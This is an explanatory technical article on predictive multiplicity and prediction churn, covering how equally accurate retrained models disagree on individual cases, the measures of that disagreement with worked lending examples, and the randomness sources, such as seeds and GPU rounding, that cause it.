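# Predictive multiplicity and prediction churn: when equally accurate retrained models disagree about the same case

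## What it means for equally accurate models to disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same individual cases. Prediction churn, a closely related quantity, is the share of cases on which two particular models give different labels. (It is unrelated to customer churn, which refers to customers leaving a service.) Both matter wherever people use a model's output to decide an individual case, such as whether to approve a loan, how to diagnose a patient or whether to synthesise a molecule. A developer who retrains a model often gets about the same accuracy but different predictions for some of the applicants, patients or molecules.

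### One training run, one model

Supervised training uses examples that each pair an input, such as a borrower's income and debts, with a label recording the right answer, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The developer keeps some labelled examples out of training as a test set. The trained model's test accuracy is the share of the test set that it labels correctly.

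Parts of this process are random. A neural network starts from random parameters, the program shuffles the examples into small batches, and with images it often adds random crops or mirrorings. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Each execution of the whole procedure is called a training run and produces one model. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classifies the developer's choice of seed as arbitrary, rather than intentional or conventional.

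### Why accuracy can stand still while answers move

Accuracy is an average over the test set, so gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the churn measure for developers who replace one version of a model with the next. In the paper's example, model A has 90% accuracy and model B has 91%, and churn between them can range from 1% at best to 19% at worst. It is 1% if B keeps all of A's correct answers and corrects another 1% of cases. It is 19% if A is right on the 9% of cases that B gets wrong and B is right on the 10% that A gets wrong.

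With two possible labels the arithmetic is exact. Two models disagree on a case precisely when one of them is right and the other wrong, so

churn = e_A + e_B − 2b

where e_A and e_B are the two error rates and b is the share of cases that both models get wrong. Test accuracy gives the error rates and leaves b open. Two models with 10% error each can have any churn from zero, if they err on the same cases, to 20%, if they share no errors. With more than two labels, models can also be wrong in different ways and the formula fails, but the upper limit survives. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that churn never exceeds the sum of the two error rates, since at least one of two disagreeing models must be wrong. Within that limit, a developer has to measure churn separately. The measurement needs no labels, because it only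 compares one model's answers with another's.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network five times on the same data from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The runs averaged about 91.7% accuracy, and two runs disagreed on about 8.0% of the test images, roughly half the maximum possible at that accuracy.

Language models show the same effect, though its size varies by task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, further trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on 13 tasks with five random seeds each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy hardly varied (mean 85.05%, standard deviation 0.24 points), yet two runs still gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, runs disagreed on about a third of the questions, but accuracy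 also varied widely between seeds. Part of that disagreement therefore comes from some runs being worse, which is a more familiar problem than disagreement between equally accurate models.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained a small network ten times on each of nine chemistry datasets. Each run used a different bootstrap, a random resample of the training set in which some examples recur and others drop out. Depending on the dataset, two retrainings differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy and disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. On the drug-discovery dataset BACE, which has 242 test molecules, they differed by 1.8 points and disagreed on 16.1%, or about 39 molecules. In a typical pair, one model was right on about 22 of those and the other on about 17, and the accuracy gap reflects only the difference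 between these two counts. Two bootstraps share only about 40% of the original examples, however, which is a fairly drastic change of data. An update that adds a few new records would change the training set far less.

### The spread of answers for one input

Churn averages over many cases. To see how much the prediction for one case varies, researchers can retrain a model many times and compare the answers for that case. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* with 100 logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability. They fitted each model to a different resample of the COMPAS data, records of US defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. All 100 models predicted that "Individual 1" in the test set would reoffend. The models split evenly on "Individual 2", so the prediction for that person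 would depend on which model an agency deployed.

Cooper and colleagues define the variance for one input as the expected disagreement between two models from the same training procedure. Suppose B models give the input one label B₀ times and the other label B₁ times. If every disagreement counts equally, the estimate is the share of pairs that disagree:

variance = 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The probability that two of the 100 models disagree is zero for Individual 1. For Individual 2 it is 2 × 50 × 50 / (100 × 99), or about 0.505, and a 90–10 split would give 0.18. Self-consistency is the probability that two models agree on the case, which is one minus the probability that they disagree. The formula does not use the true label, so 100 models can be perfectly self-consistent and all wrong.

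Averaged over the test inputs, this variance is the expected churn between two runs. Prastalo and Jablonka define churn this way, starting from the single input. The same average can come from very different distributions of disagreement across inputs. With two possible labels and ten retrainings, the models can split no more evenly than five to five on an input, which makes 25 of the 45 pairs of models disagree. An average of 16.1% on BACE therefore means that at least 29% of the test molecules changed label across the ten retrainings. The share is larger if the models split less evenly on some of those molecules.

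### Why the data leave room for many models

Equally accurate models can disagree partly because a model can have more parameters than the training data determines. Suppose a model with two parameters and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 1. Every pair of parameters with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, and these pairs form a line. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both parameters by equal amounts here, so the starting point determines where on the line it stops. It reaches (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 0) and (1.5, −0.5) from (1, −1). For the new input (0, 1), the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs −0.5. If the sign of the output sets the label, the two models give opposite answers even though neither has any training error.

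Y. Cooper proved a general version in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018). If a network has more parameters (n) than training examples (d), the parameter settings with zero loss generically form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, provided any exist. In wide enough networks, they do. For models with q outputs, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the dimension as D − qN, where D is the number of parameters and N is the number of examples.

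The theorem is about parameter settings, however, and different settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. So the surface makes disagreement possible but doesn't determine how much there will be.

Equally accurate models can also disagree without surplus parameters. The COMPAS logistic regressions have far fewer parameters than training examples, yet they split evenly on Individual 2 because small changes in a finite, noisy sample shift the best fit. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, separates this statistical source, which shrinks as the sample grows, from structural sources in the problem (several separate minima of the loss, unrecorded variables) and from sources in the training procedure. More data of the same kind will not remove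 the structural sources.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed that a class of functions often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error rate. He named this pattern after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In his simplest example, an analyst wants the best five variables for a regression from 30 candidates. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three example equations, and no variable appears in all three. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from random weights each time, and finding 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

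Breiman criticized the practice of fitting one model and treating it as a description of nature's mechanism. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual goodness-of-fit tests, and reach different conclusions about which variables matter. The tests give only a yes or a no, so they cannot show which model is closer to the truth. This argument is about explanations, and it holds even when the models' predictions agree. If two input variables are almost identical, one model can rely on the first and another on the second, and both can label every case the same way.

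The argument has held up better than the same essay's claim that accurate models generally have to be complex. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts the Rashomon effect and uses it to dispute that claim, arguing that when a problem has many good models, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin limits this argument to noisy problems, such as those involving criminal justice or medical records. Rudin shares Breiman's scepticism about inferring causes and recommends methods that do not depend on any single fitted model.

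### Four classifiers and 100 points

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, moved the question from explanations to predictions. Their smallest example has 100 points with two features, each either 0 or 1, and 25 points at each of the four combinations. A point is positive if exactly one of its features is 1. A linear classifier draws a straight line and labels everything on one side positive. No straight line separates these points correctly, and the best that any line can do is to get one corner wrong. Four classifiers manage that, each at the expense of a different corner (errors in bold):

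| Features (25 points each) | True label | Classifier a | Classifier b | Classifier c | Classifier d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | **+** |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | **−** | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | **+** | − | − | − |

Each classifier misclassifies the 25 points at a different corner, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points, the most possible when each has a 25% error rate. Across all four, the predicted label of every point depends on which classifier is chosen. More data in the same proportions would leave the classifiers tied, but a model that can also use the product of the two features can label every point correctly.

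The example is deliberately extreme. Real models seldom tie exactly, so Marx and colleagues count a model as competing if its error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. They allow this tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment. Later work mostly calls the competing models the Rashomon set.

### Multiplicity, churn and underspecification

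Predictive multiplicity is a property of a prediction problem and a set of good models taken together. The 100 points have predictive multiplicity for linear classifiers even if nobody ever trains more than one of them.

Churn compares two given models, and between classifiers a and b it is 50%. A program that always returned classifier a would have no churn between runs, but classifier b would still be equally accurate, so fixing the random seed hides multiplicity without removing it. Churn and multiplicity do tend to affect the same cases. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) found that the cases on which a set of good models conflicted often included most of those that flipped when they updated a model with new data.

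D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Some of these models may fail in conditions that the test set does not cover, so they use stress tests, which probe specific behaviours beyond average accuracy. Suppose the random seed determines which of the four classifiers a procedure returns. Each classifier scores 75% on the test set, but if all the cases in use come from the corner (1, 1), classifier a gets every one wrong and the other three get them all right.

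## Computing how much a set of models disagrees

Churn compares two models, but someone who has trained a model five or a hundred times has many pairs to compare. They can summarise these comparisons in several ways, which give quite different numbers. Some measures average over the models to estimate how much a typical retraining would change. Others take the worst case over the models to show how much could depend on which one is chosen. We can compute both by hand in a small example.

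### Ten people and five models

Suppose a lender trains five models to predict whether borrowers will repay (+) or default (−) and tests them on ten people whose outcomes it knows. People 1 to 5 repaid and people 6 to 10 defaulted. Errors are in bold.

| Person | True label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | **−** | **−** | + | + | **−** | 0.4 |
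| 2 | + | + | + | **−** | **−** | + | 0.4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 1 |
| 6 | − | **+** | − | **+** | − | − | 0.4 |
| 7 | − | − | **+** | − | **+** | − | 0.4 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | **+** | 0.6 |
| 9, 10 | − | − | − | − | − | − | 1 |

Each model makes two errors, so all five are 80% accurate. Each also predicts that five people will repay, so the lender could not tell the models apart by their approval rates either. But the models disagree about five of the ten people.

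### Typical disagreement: pairs and self-consistency

Mean pairwise disagreement is the average churn over all pairs of models. B models form B(B − 1)/2 pairs, so

mean pairwise disagreement = (sum of churn over all pairs) / (B(B − 1)/2)

The five models form ten pairs. Six of these pairs disagree about two people each, and the other four (1 and 4, 2 and 3, 3 and 5, 4 and 5) disagree about four people each. That makes 28 disagreements, an average of 2.8 per pair, or 28% of the ten people. This is the right figure for a lender that wants to know how many predictions will change, on average, when it retrains with the same procedure.

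Self-consistency does the same count person by person, with B₀ and B₁ again the numbers of models that predict each label:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

For person 1 the models split three to two, which gives 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. For person 8 they split four to one, which gives 0.6. The five people on whom all the models agree score 1. The average over all ten people is 0.72, which equals one minus the mean pairwise disagreement.

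With two labels, two runs drawn from an unlimited supply must agree at least half the time. The estimate can fall below 0.5 in a small set because the formula never pairs a model with itself. Its minimum, reached when the models split as evenly as possible, is 0.4 with five models and about 0.495 with 101, the number that Cooper and colleagues usually train. Person 1's 0.4 therefore indicates that the five models' predictions are as inconsistent as coin flips, not more so.

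Five models are also too few to establish that any one person's prediction is stable. If half of all possible runs would predict repayment for someone, five runs will still agree by chance one time in 16. Among 1,000 such people, about 62 would appear to have stable predictions. With ten runs, only about two would. A small number of models works much better for estimating an average over many people than for drawing a conclusion about one person.

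### Worst cases: ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues define two measures relative to a reference model h₀, usually the one that the developer would deploy. Write 1(h(x) ≠ h₀(x)) for a quantity that is 1 when model h disagrees with the reference on case x and 0 when it agrees. Then

ambiguity = average over cases of [maximum over competing models h of 1(h(x) ≠ h₀(x))]

discrepancy = maximum over competing models h of [average over cases of 1(h(x) ≠ h₀(x))]

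The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model disagrees with the reference model, and that model can differ from person to person. Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom any single competing model disagrees with the reference model.

With model 1 as the reference, models 2, 3 and 5 each disagree with it about two people. Model 4 disagrees about the most, four (1, 2, 6 and 7), so discrepancy is 40%. Model 5 also disagrees about person 8, so five people have at least one model against the reference and ambiguity is 50%, although replacing model 1 with any single other model would change at most four of those five predictions.

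Discrepancy is useful to a developer who is about to replace one model with another and wants to know how many decisions the switch could change at most. Ambiguity is useful to an auditor or an applicant. Marx and colleagues treat it as the number of people whose predictions depend on the choice of model, and argue that these people should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

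In a fixed set of models, ambiguity is the same whichever model is the reference, because when two models disagree about a person, at least one of them must differ from the reference. Discrepancy can change with the reference, though in this table it is 40% whichever of the five models is used.

The definitions cover the whole Rashomon set, but a lender with five trained models has only a few of its members, so the values it computes from them are lower bounds. On the COMPAS arrest data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 10% among 1,100 logistic regressions, but 44% when they used integer programming to search all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the lowest error.

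### What accuracy implies about disagreement

Churn between two models cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

The bound on discrepancy follows from it. Let e₀ be the reference model's error rate and ε the error tolerance. A competing model has, by definition, an error rate of at most e₀ + ε. Its churn against the reference is then at most e₀ + (e₀ + ε). Since this is true of every competing model, it is true of the one that disagrees most:

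discrepancy ≤ 2e₀ + ε

The argument holds only if the errors and disagreements are counted on the same cases. In the table, e₀ is 20% and the tolerance is zero because all five models are equally accurate. The bound is therefore 40%, and model 4 reaches it because it shares no errors with model 1.

Marx and colleagues conclude that developers should measure multiplicity against the best model they can get, because a less accurate reference model allows more conflicting predictions. If the reference model has 2% error and the tolerance is one point, the discrepancy cannot exceed 5%. For inaccurate models, the bound is too loose to be very useful. Their reference model on the COMPAS arrest data had a training error of 32.7%, so the bound at a tolerance of one point was 66.4%, but the actual discrepancy was 17%.

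Ambiguity has no similar limit. With K competing models, it can be up to K times the discrepancy, since each model may change the predictions for different people. In the earlier example, four linear classifiers were enough to produce conflicting predictions for all 100 points, although no two of them disagreed on more than half.

### What happens as models are added

Suppose the lender had stopped after two, three or four models, still with model 1 as the reference:

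| Models trained | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Mean pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 to 3 | 40% | 20% | 26.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 40% | 40% | 26.7% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 40% | 28% |

Adding a model can lower mean pairwise disagreement, but it can never lower ambiguity or discrepancy, because each of those is a maximum over a larger set. If a sixth run gave the same predictions as model 1, the mean would drop to 25.3% and the two worst-case figures would not change.

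The difference becomes large with many runs. Suppose that 2% of all possible runs would reject a certain applicant and 98% would accept. Two runs disagree about this person with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, however many models the lender trains. The chance that B runs include at least one conflict is

1 − 0.98^B − 0.02^B

which is 10% for five runs, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. Someone who trains 100 models will therefore report a much higher ambiguity than someone who trains five, even if both use the same procedure on the same data. More runs give a more precise estimate of pairwise disagreement, but for ambiguity they change the quantity being estimated. Two ambiguity figures from reruns are comparable only if they come from the same number of models.

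The choice of tolerance also affects the results. Another model that is wrong about people 3, 4 and 9 would be 70% accurate. It would be excluded at a tolerance of zero but included at a tolerance of ten percentage points, raising ambiguity from 50% to 80% and discrepancy from 40% to 50%. A developer would probably not call a model with 50% more errors "equally good", but both measures can be computed at any tolerance. Marx and colleagues avoid relying on a single choice by plotting both measures against the tolerance.

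### Scores instead of labels

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a probability of repayment, and a threshold turns it into a label. The measures so far use only the labels. Here are possible scores for three of the ten people, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Range | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.90 | yes |
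| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 | no |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 | yes |

The models give person 1 sharply conflicting scores. They give person 8 nearly the same score, and the label changes only because the scores fall on both sides of the threshold. Person 3 gets the same label from every model, although one model puts the probability of repayment near 1 and another puts it near 0.5. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7 without changing the models, all five reject person 8, and they split three to two on person 3.

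**Surrogate churn.** Bhojanapalli and colleagues adapt churn to scores. For each case they take a model's list of class probabilities, divide every entry by the largest one and raise the results to a power α. They do this for both models, add up the absolute differences between the two lists, halve the sum and average over cases:

surrogate churn = average over cases of ½ Σ | (f₁/max f₁)^α − (f₂/max f₂)^α |

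Here f₁ and f₂ are the two models' probabilities, and the sum runs over classes. With α = 1, person 8, whose label changes between models 1 and 5, contributes only 0.08, less than the 0.38 from person 3, whose label stays the same. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn, and person 8's contribution rises to 0.55 at α = 10 and almost 1 at α = 100.

On CIFAR-10, two runs disagreed on about 8.0% of images, and the surrogate churn at α = 1 was 9.2%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues infer that the flips are not merely an effect of near ties. That is plausible, but the average doesn't quite prove it, because changes in confidence like person 3's also raise the average. Surrogate churn for the flipped images alone would be better evidence.

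**Viable prediction range.** The simplest summary of one person's scores is the lowest and highest that any competing model gives. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) call this the viable prediction range in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*. It suits decisions that use the risk itself, such as setting an interest rate or choosing a treatment. In their example, two models give the same yes-or-no answers on 400 points and have nearly the same loss (0.41 and 0.42), but one estimates a case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. There may be values within the range that no competing model produces. As with ambiguity, a range from five trained models may be narrower than the range over the full set of competing models.

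Watson-Daniels and colleagues also redefine ambiguity and discrepancy for scores. Two predictions now conflict if they differ by at least a chosen amount δ. With model 1 as the reference and δ = 0.2, persons 1 and 3 have conflicting predictions. If labels were compared instead, persons 1 and 8 would have them. The right δ depends on the use, because a difference of five points may matter to a doctor but not to a lender. If an organisation does not use the model for anyone with conflicting predictions, ambiguity is also the share of cases it must decide another way.

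**Rashomon capacity.** A range works for a single probability, but with ten classes each model gives a list of ten. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, reduce the spread of these lists for one case to a number between 1 and c, where c is the number of classes. It is 1 if all models give identical scores. It is c only if, for every class, some competing model assigns that class a probability of 1. The definition is

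capacity = 2^C, where C = max over weights w of [min over q of Σ w_h · KL(h(x) ‖ q)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in bits. The distribution q acts as a centre for the models' scores, and the weights w maximize the average distance from that centre. The name "capacity" comes from information theory, which uses the same formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel.

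For person 1, the extreme scores are 0.10 and 0.90. Each has a weight of one half, so the centre is (0.5, 0.5). Both extremes lie 0.531 bits from the centre, so the capacity is 2^0.531, or about 1.44. The capacity is 1.13 for person 3 and 1.001 for person 8.

Hsu and Calmon prove that, for each case, the whole Rashomon set has the same capacity as some subset of at most c models, where c is the number of classes. This holds even if the set is infinite. With two classes, the subset consists of the models at the two ends of the viable prediction range, so the capacity adds no information to the range. The capacity is more useful with many classes. The number of models is a poor guide to the capacity. In one of their examples, three models give a case scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and the capacity is about 1.01. In another, two models give scores of 0.85 and 0.10, and the capacity is about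 1.37.

The capacity's scale is hard to interpret. Person 1's models conflict almost as much as they could, but their capacity of 1.44 is less than halfway from 1 to 2. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when the scores vary a lot. It is much easier to interpret when computed from labels instead of scores, because it then equals the number of different labels the models predict, which is 2 for persons 1 and 8, and 1 for person 3.

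They advise reporting multiplicity for both scores and decisions, and the example of the three people shows why. Whether person 8 gets the loan depends on which model is used, even though person 8's scores differ by at most 0.04 and an engineer could reasonably call the flip a technicality of the threshold.

**Comparing whole distributions of scores.** Another approach compares how a model's scores are distributed over the test set. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, object that accuracy and churn consider only decisions and ignore differences in the functions that the models have learned. They take the gap between a network's outputs for the two classes on every test case and compare the distribution of these gaps with the average distribution over many runs. Their measure, the α-trimming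 level, is based on how large a fraction of the test cases one must discount before a statistical test accepts the two distributions as the same. (This α has nothing to do with the power in surrogate churn.)

Comparing score distributions can show that one run is unusual even when its accuracy is typical. It cannot show whether models disagree about particular people, because a distribution does not record who received which score. If models 1 and 4 each gave 0.9 to the five people they approve and 0.1 to everyone else, their distributions would be identical, but they would still disagree about four of the ten people.

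### A low average with a few coin flips

The same mean pairwise disagreement can be spread across everyone or concentrated in a few people. Suppose two runs disagree, on average, on 2% of 1,000 people. Each of the 1,000 might have about a 1% chance of an unusual prediction in any given run. Alternatively, 960 people might always get the same prediction, while the other 40 have a 50% chance of either prediction in each run. Only the second case has an identifiable group of people for whom the model's prediction is arbitrary.

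The ten-person table is closer to the second situation. Persons 1, 2, 6 and 7 account for 24 of the 28 disagreements. Ambiguity does not help find them, because it counts person 8, on whom four of the five models agree, the same as person 1.

Cooper and colleagues show how self-consistency varies from person to person by plotting the share of people at or below each level. For random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) trained on COMPAS, about half of the people were below 0.7 and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. They draw a separate curve for each demographic group and use the area between two curves to measure how much arbitrariness differs between the groups. In a standard income dataset, the area between the curves for men and women was 0.127, and predictions were less consistent for men.

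### Ensemble margin and local variability

All these measures need many models, and an organisation may be able to run only a few. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score that a small ensemble can compute for each case, where an ensemble is a group of models whose scores are averaged. It has two parts:

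consistency = | f̄(x) − ½ | − average over models and nearby points of | f_k(x) − f_k(v) |

The first part of the measure is the ensemble margin, the distance of the average score f̄(x) from the threshold of one half. The second is the local variability, which is how much each model's score f_k changes when the input is moved a short fixed distance in random directions to nearby points v. For language models, the random changes apply to the numerical representation of the text. A high value of the measure means the average score is far from the threshold and the models' scores change little when the input changes slightly.

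The average scores for persons 1, 3 and 8 are 0.44, 0.75 and 0.492, so their margins are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.008. If the local variability is 0.03 for each of them, their consistency scores are 0.03, 0.22 and −0.022. A lender that sends everyone with a consistency score below 0.1 to a human reviewer would send persons 1 and 8 and let the ensemble decide about person 3. The score does not distinguish between cases where the models contradict each other and cases where they are all undecided. This may not matter for deciding whom to review, but it makes the score a poor description of disagreement.

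Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) with different random seeds and kept 100 for each combination of model and dataset, all within three percentage points of the lowest error. They drew small ensembles from the 100 and checked how well various scores ranked the test cases by the disagreement in the full set. The new score and a close variant of it had the highest rank correlations with every multiplicity measure they tried. The margin alone and the local variability alone did worse. Most of the gain from averaging models came from increasing the number of models from one to five.

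They also tested agreement as a rule for deciding which cases to send to a human. On a task of recognising paraphrases, a single model failed to flag about 40% of its own errors. This fell to about 25% with an ensemble of three and about 15% with all 100 models. The method requires extra review, because their rule for setting the threshold allows the share of reviewed cases to exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. No measure of agreement can flag an error that every model makes with confidence.

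A theorem supports the use of small ensembles, but only for cases on which the models hardly differ. If the full set's score for a case is high, a random ensemble's score will probably be nearly as high, with a probability that approaches 1 as the ensemble and the number of nearby points grow. The theorem assumes that every model's score for that case lies within a fixed distance of the average. With ten models and the 0.01 margin allowed in the experiments, it guarantees nothing useful unless that distance is below about 0.013. The evidence that small ensembles work for disputed cases is therefore experimental.

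### What to report

A disagreement figure is hard to interpret without four facts.

- **The measure, with its definition.** The same ten people gave 28%, 40% and 50%. Names are not enough, since Banerjee and colleagues use "discrepancy" for the share of models that differ from a reference on one case, while Marx and colleagues use it for a share of cases. Worst-case measures also need the reference model, and measures based on labels need the threshold.
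- **The number of models, and how they were found.** Ambiguity from five reruns, from 100 reruns and from an exhaustive search are three different quantities.
- **The tolerance, and the performance metric it applies to.** Two models can be within one point of each other in accuracy and further apart in loss or calibration. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing the tolerance on a confidence interval for the reference model's loss, so that it shrinks as the test set grows.
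- **What varied between runs.** The 8.0% churn on CIFAR-10 came from changes of random seed, and the 16.1% on the BACE molecules came from resampling the training data, so the two figures do not show which of the problems is less stable.

A sufficient report for the lender might read: "We trained five models that differed only in random seed. All were 80% accurate on the same ten test cases (tolerance zero, threshold 0.5). On average, a pair of models disagreed on 28% of cases. Relative to model 1, discrepancy was 40% and ambiguity was 50%. The models split three to two on four cases."

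## Choosing what to vary between runs, and finding what causes the disagreement

The lender now knows that two of its models typically disagree about 28% of the people, but not why, and the reason affects what it should do next. More loan records would help if the lender has too few, but might do little if the models differ because of their random starting points. To find the cause, a developer can vary one thing between runs, hold everything else fixed, retrain many times and measure the churn.

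### What can differ between two runs

| Source | What changes from run to run | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers from which the network starts | Reuse the seed |
| Data order | How the program shuffles the examples into batches | Reuse the seed |
| Augmentation | The random crops and mirrorings of each image | Reuse the seed, or store the altered images |
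| Dropout | Which units of the network the program switches off at each step, a precaution against overfitting | Reuse the seed |
| Hardware arithmetic | The order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding | Use a deterministic mode, where one exists |
| Training sample | Which examples the developer happens to have | Reuse the same data |

A single seed often controls the first four sources together, so an experiment needs a separate seed for each. Summers and Dinneen (2021) use this design in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. To test initial weights with 100 runs, they use seeds 1 to 100 for the weights, keep seed 1 for the data order and switch the arithmetic to its deterministic mode. Any churn among the 100 models then comes from the initial weights.

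The reverse design fixes one source and lets the others vary. It measures how much churn a developer would remove by controlling that source, while the first design measures how much churn the source can produce alone. In neural networks, the sources usually don't contribute separate amounts that add up to the total, so the two designs may rank them differently.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, training ResNet-32, an image network, on CIFAR-10 five times per condition. On a CPU with nothing fixed, churn was 7.96%. It fell to 5.74% when all runs shared the same initial weights, but only to 7.87% when they shared the same data order and augmentation. When they shared all three, churn was zero. Accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 91.8%.

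These runs had only two sources of randomness, so fixing one meant varying the other alone. Varying only the initial weights produced 7.87% churn, and varying only data order and augmentation produced 5.74%. Those figures sum to 13.6%, far more than the 7.96% from varying both, so the results don't show that initial weights cause most of the churn and data order almost none.

### Rounding in the hardware

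When Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated the experiment on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training neural networks, churn was still 3.7% with both sources fixed. The weights of runs that should have been identical diverged within 100 training steps.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads and can combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

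Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, compared this tooling noise with the combined noise from all the seeded sources. For ResNet-50, a larger image network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, churn was 14.68% when only the tooling varied and 14.89% when only the seeds varied. It was about the same or slightly higher when both varied. In most of their other experiments, the seeds contributed more than the tooling, though not always by much.

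Their conclusion that developers should control randomness at every level or not bother seems too strong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, fixing the seeds on a GPU left 3.7% churn, compared with 5.85% when only the initial weights were fixed and 7.73% when only the data order and augmentation were fixed. How much partial control helps depends on the network and on how long it trains.

Full control can make training much slower. Across ten common image networks and three types of GPU, Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic mode took between 1% and 111% more GPU time than normal training. For a test network with large filters on an older GPU, it took about seven and a half times as long. Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, but rounding can still cause models trained on them to disagree. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on a TPU with all 50,000 training images in a single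 batch, so the order of the images made no mathematical difference. Models trained with different orders still disagreed, because the order changed the rounding.

### Why studies blamed different sources

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, lists several contradictory findings about which source of variation between runs matters most. Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered less than initial weights when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was too low. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also pointed to initial weights, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more.

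Summers and Dinneen offered a way to resolve this dispute. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, 100 times for each source of randomness. Varying the initial weights, data order, augmentation or GPU arithmetic alone produced churn of between 10.5% and 10.7%, and varying all of them together produced 10.7%. To find the smallest change that would have the same effect, they changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount that the computer can represent, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Models that differed only in this way disagreed on 10.6% of the test images.

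In one such pair, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 points after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 points after the third. By the end both were about 90% accurate, but they had become different models. This is less surprising given that a gap of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ has to double only 34 times to reach 1, and these networks trained for roughly 49,000 steps.

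Training is therefore unstable, in that it amplifies tiny differences. Any source of variation that changes the weights at all will produce at least as much churn as the one-bit change. Once two runs have fully separated, a second source cannot separate them much further, which is why the sources' individual contributions don't sum to the total churn. If every source can produce nearly the full amount, none of them is the main cause, and the churn is better understood as a property of the training procedure.

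The same pattern appeared in a small language model, where the one-bit change gave 17.7% churn and all sources together gave 17.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. The pattern did not hold on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where the one-bit change gave 0.30% churn and all sources together gave 0.56%. It also did not hold for linear models, which have no hidden layers. A one-bit change altered none of their predictions, and entirely new initial weights altered only 0.5%. With one fully connected hidden layer added, a one-bit change altered 23.4% of predictions.

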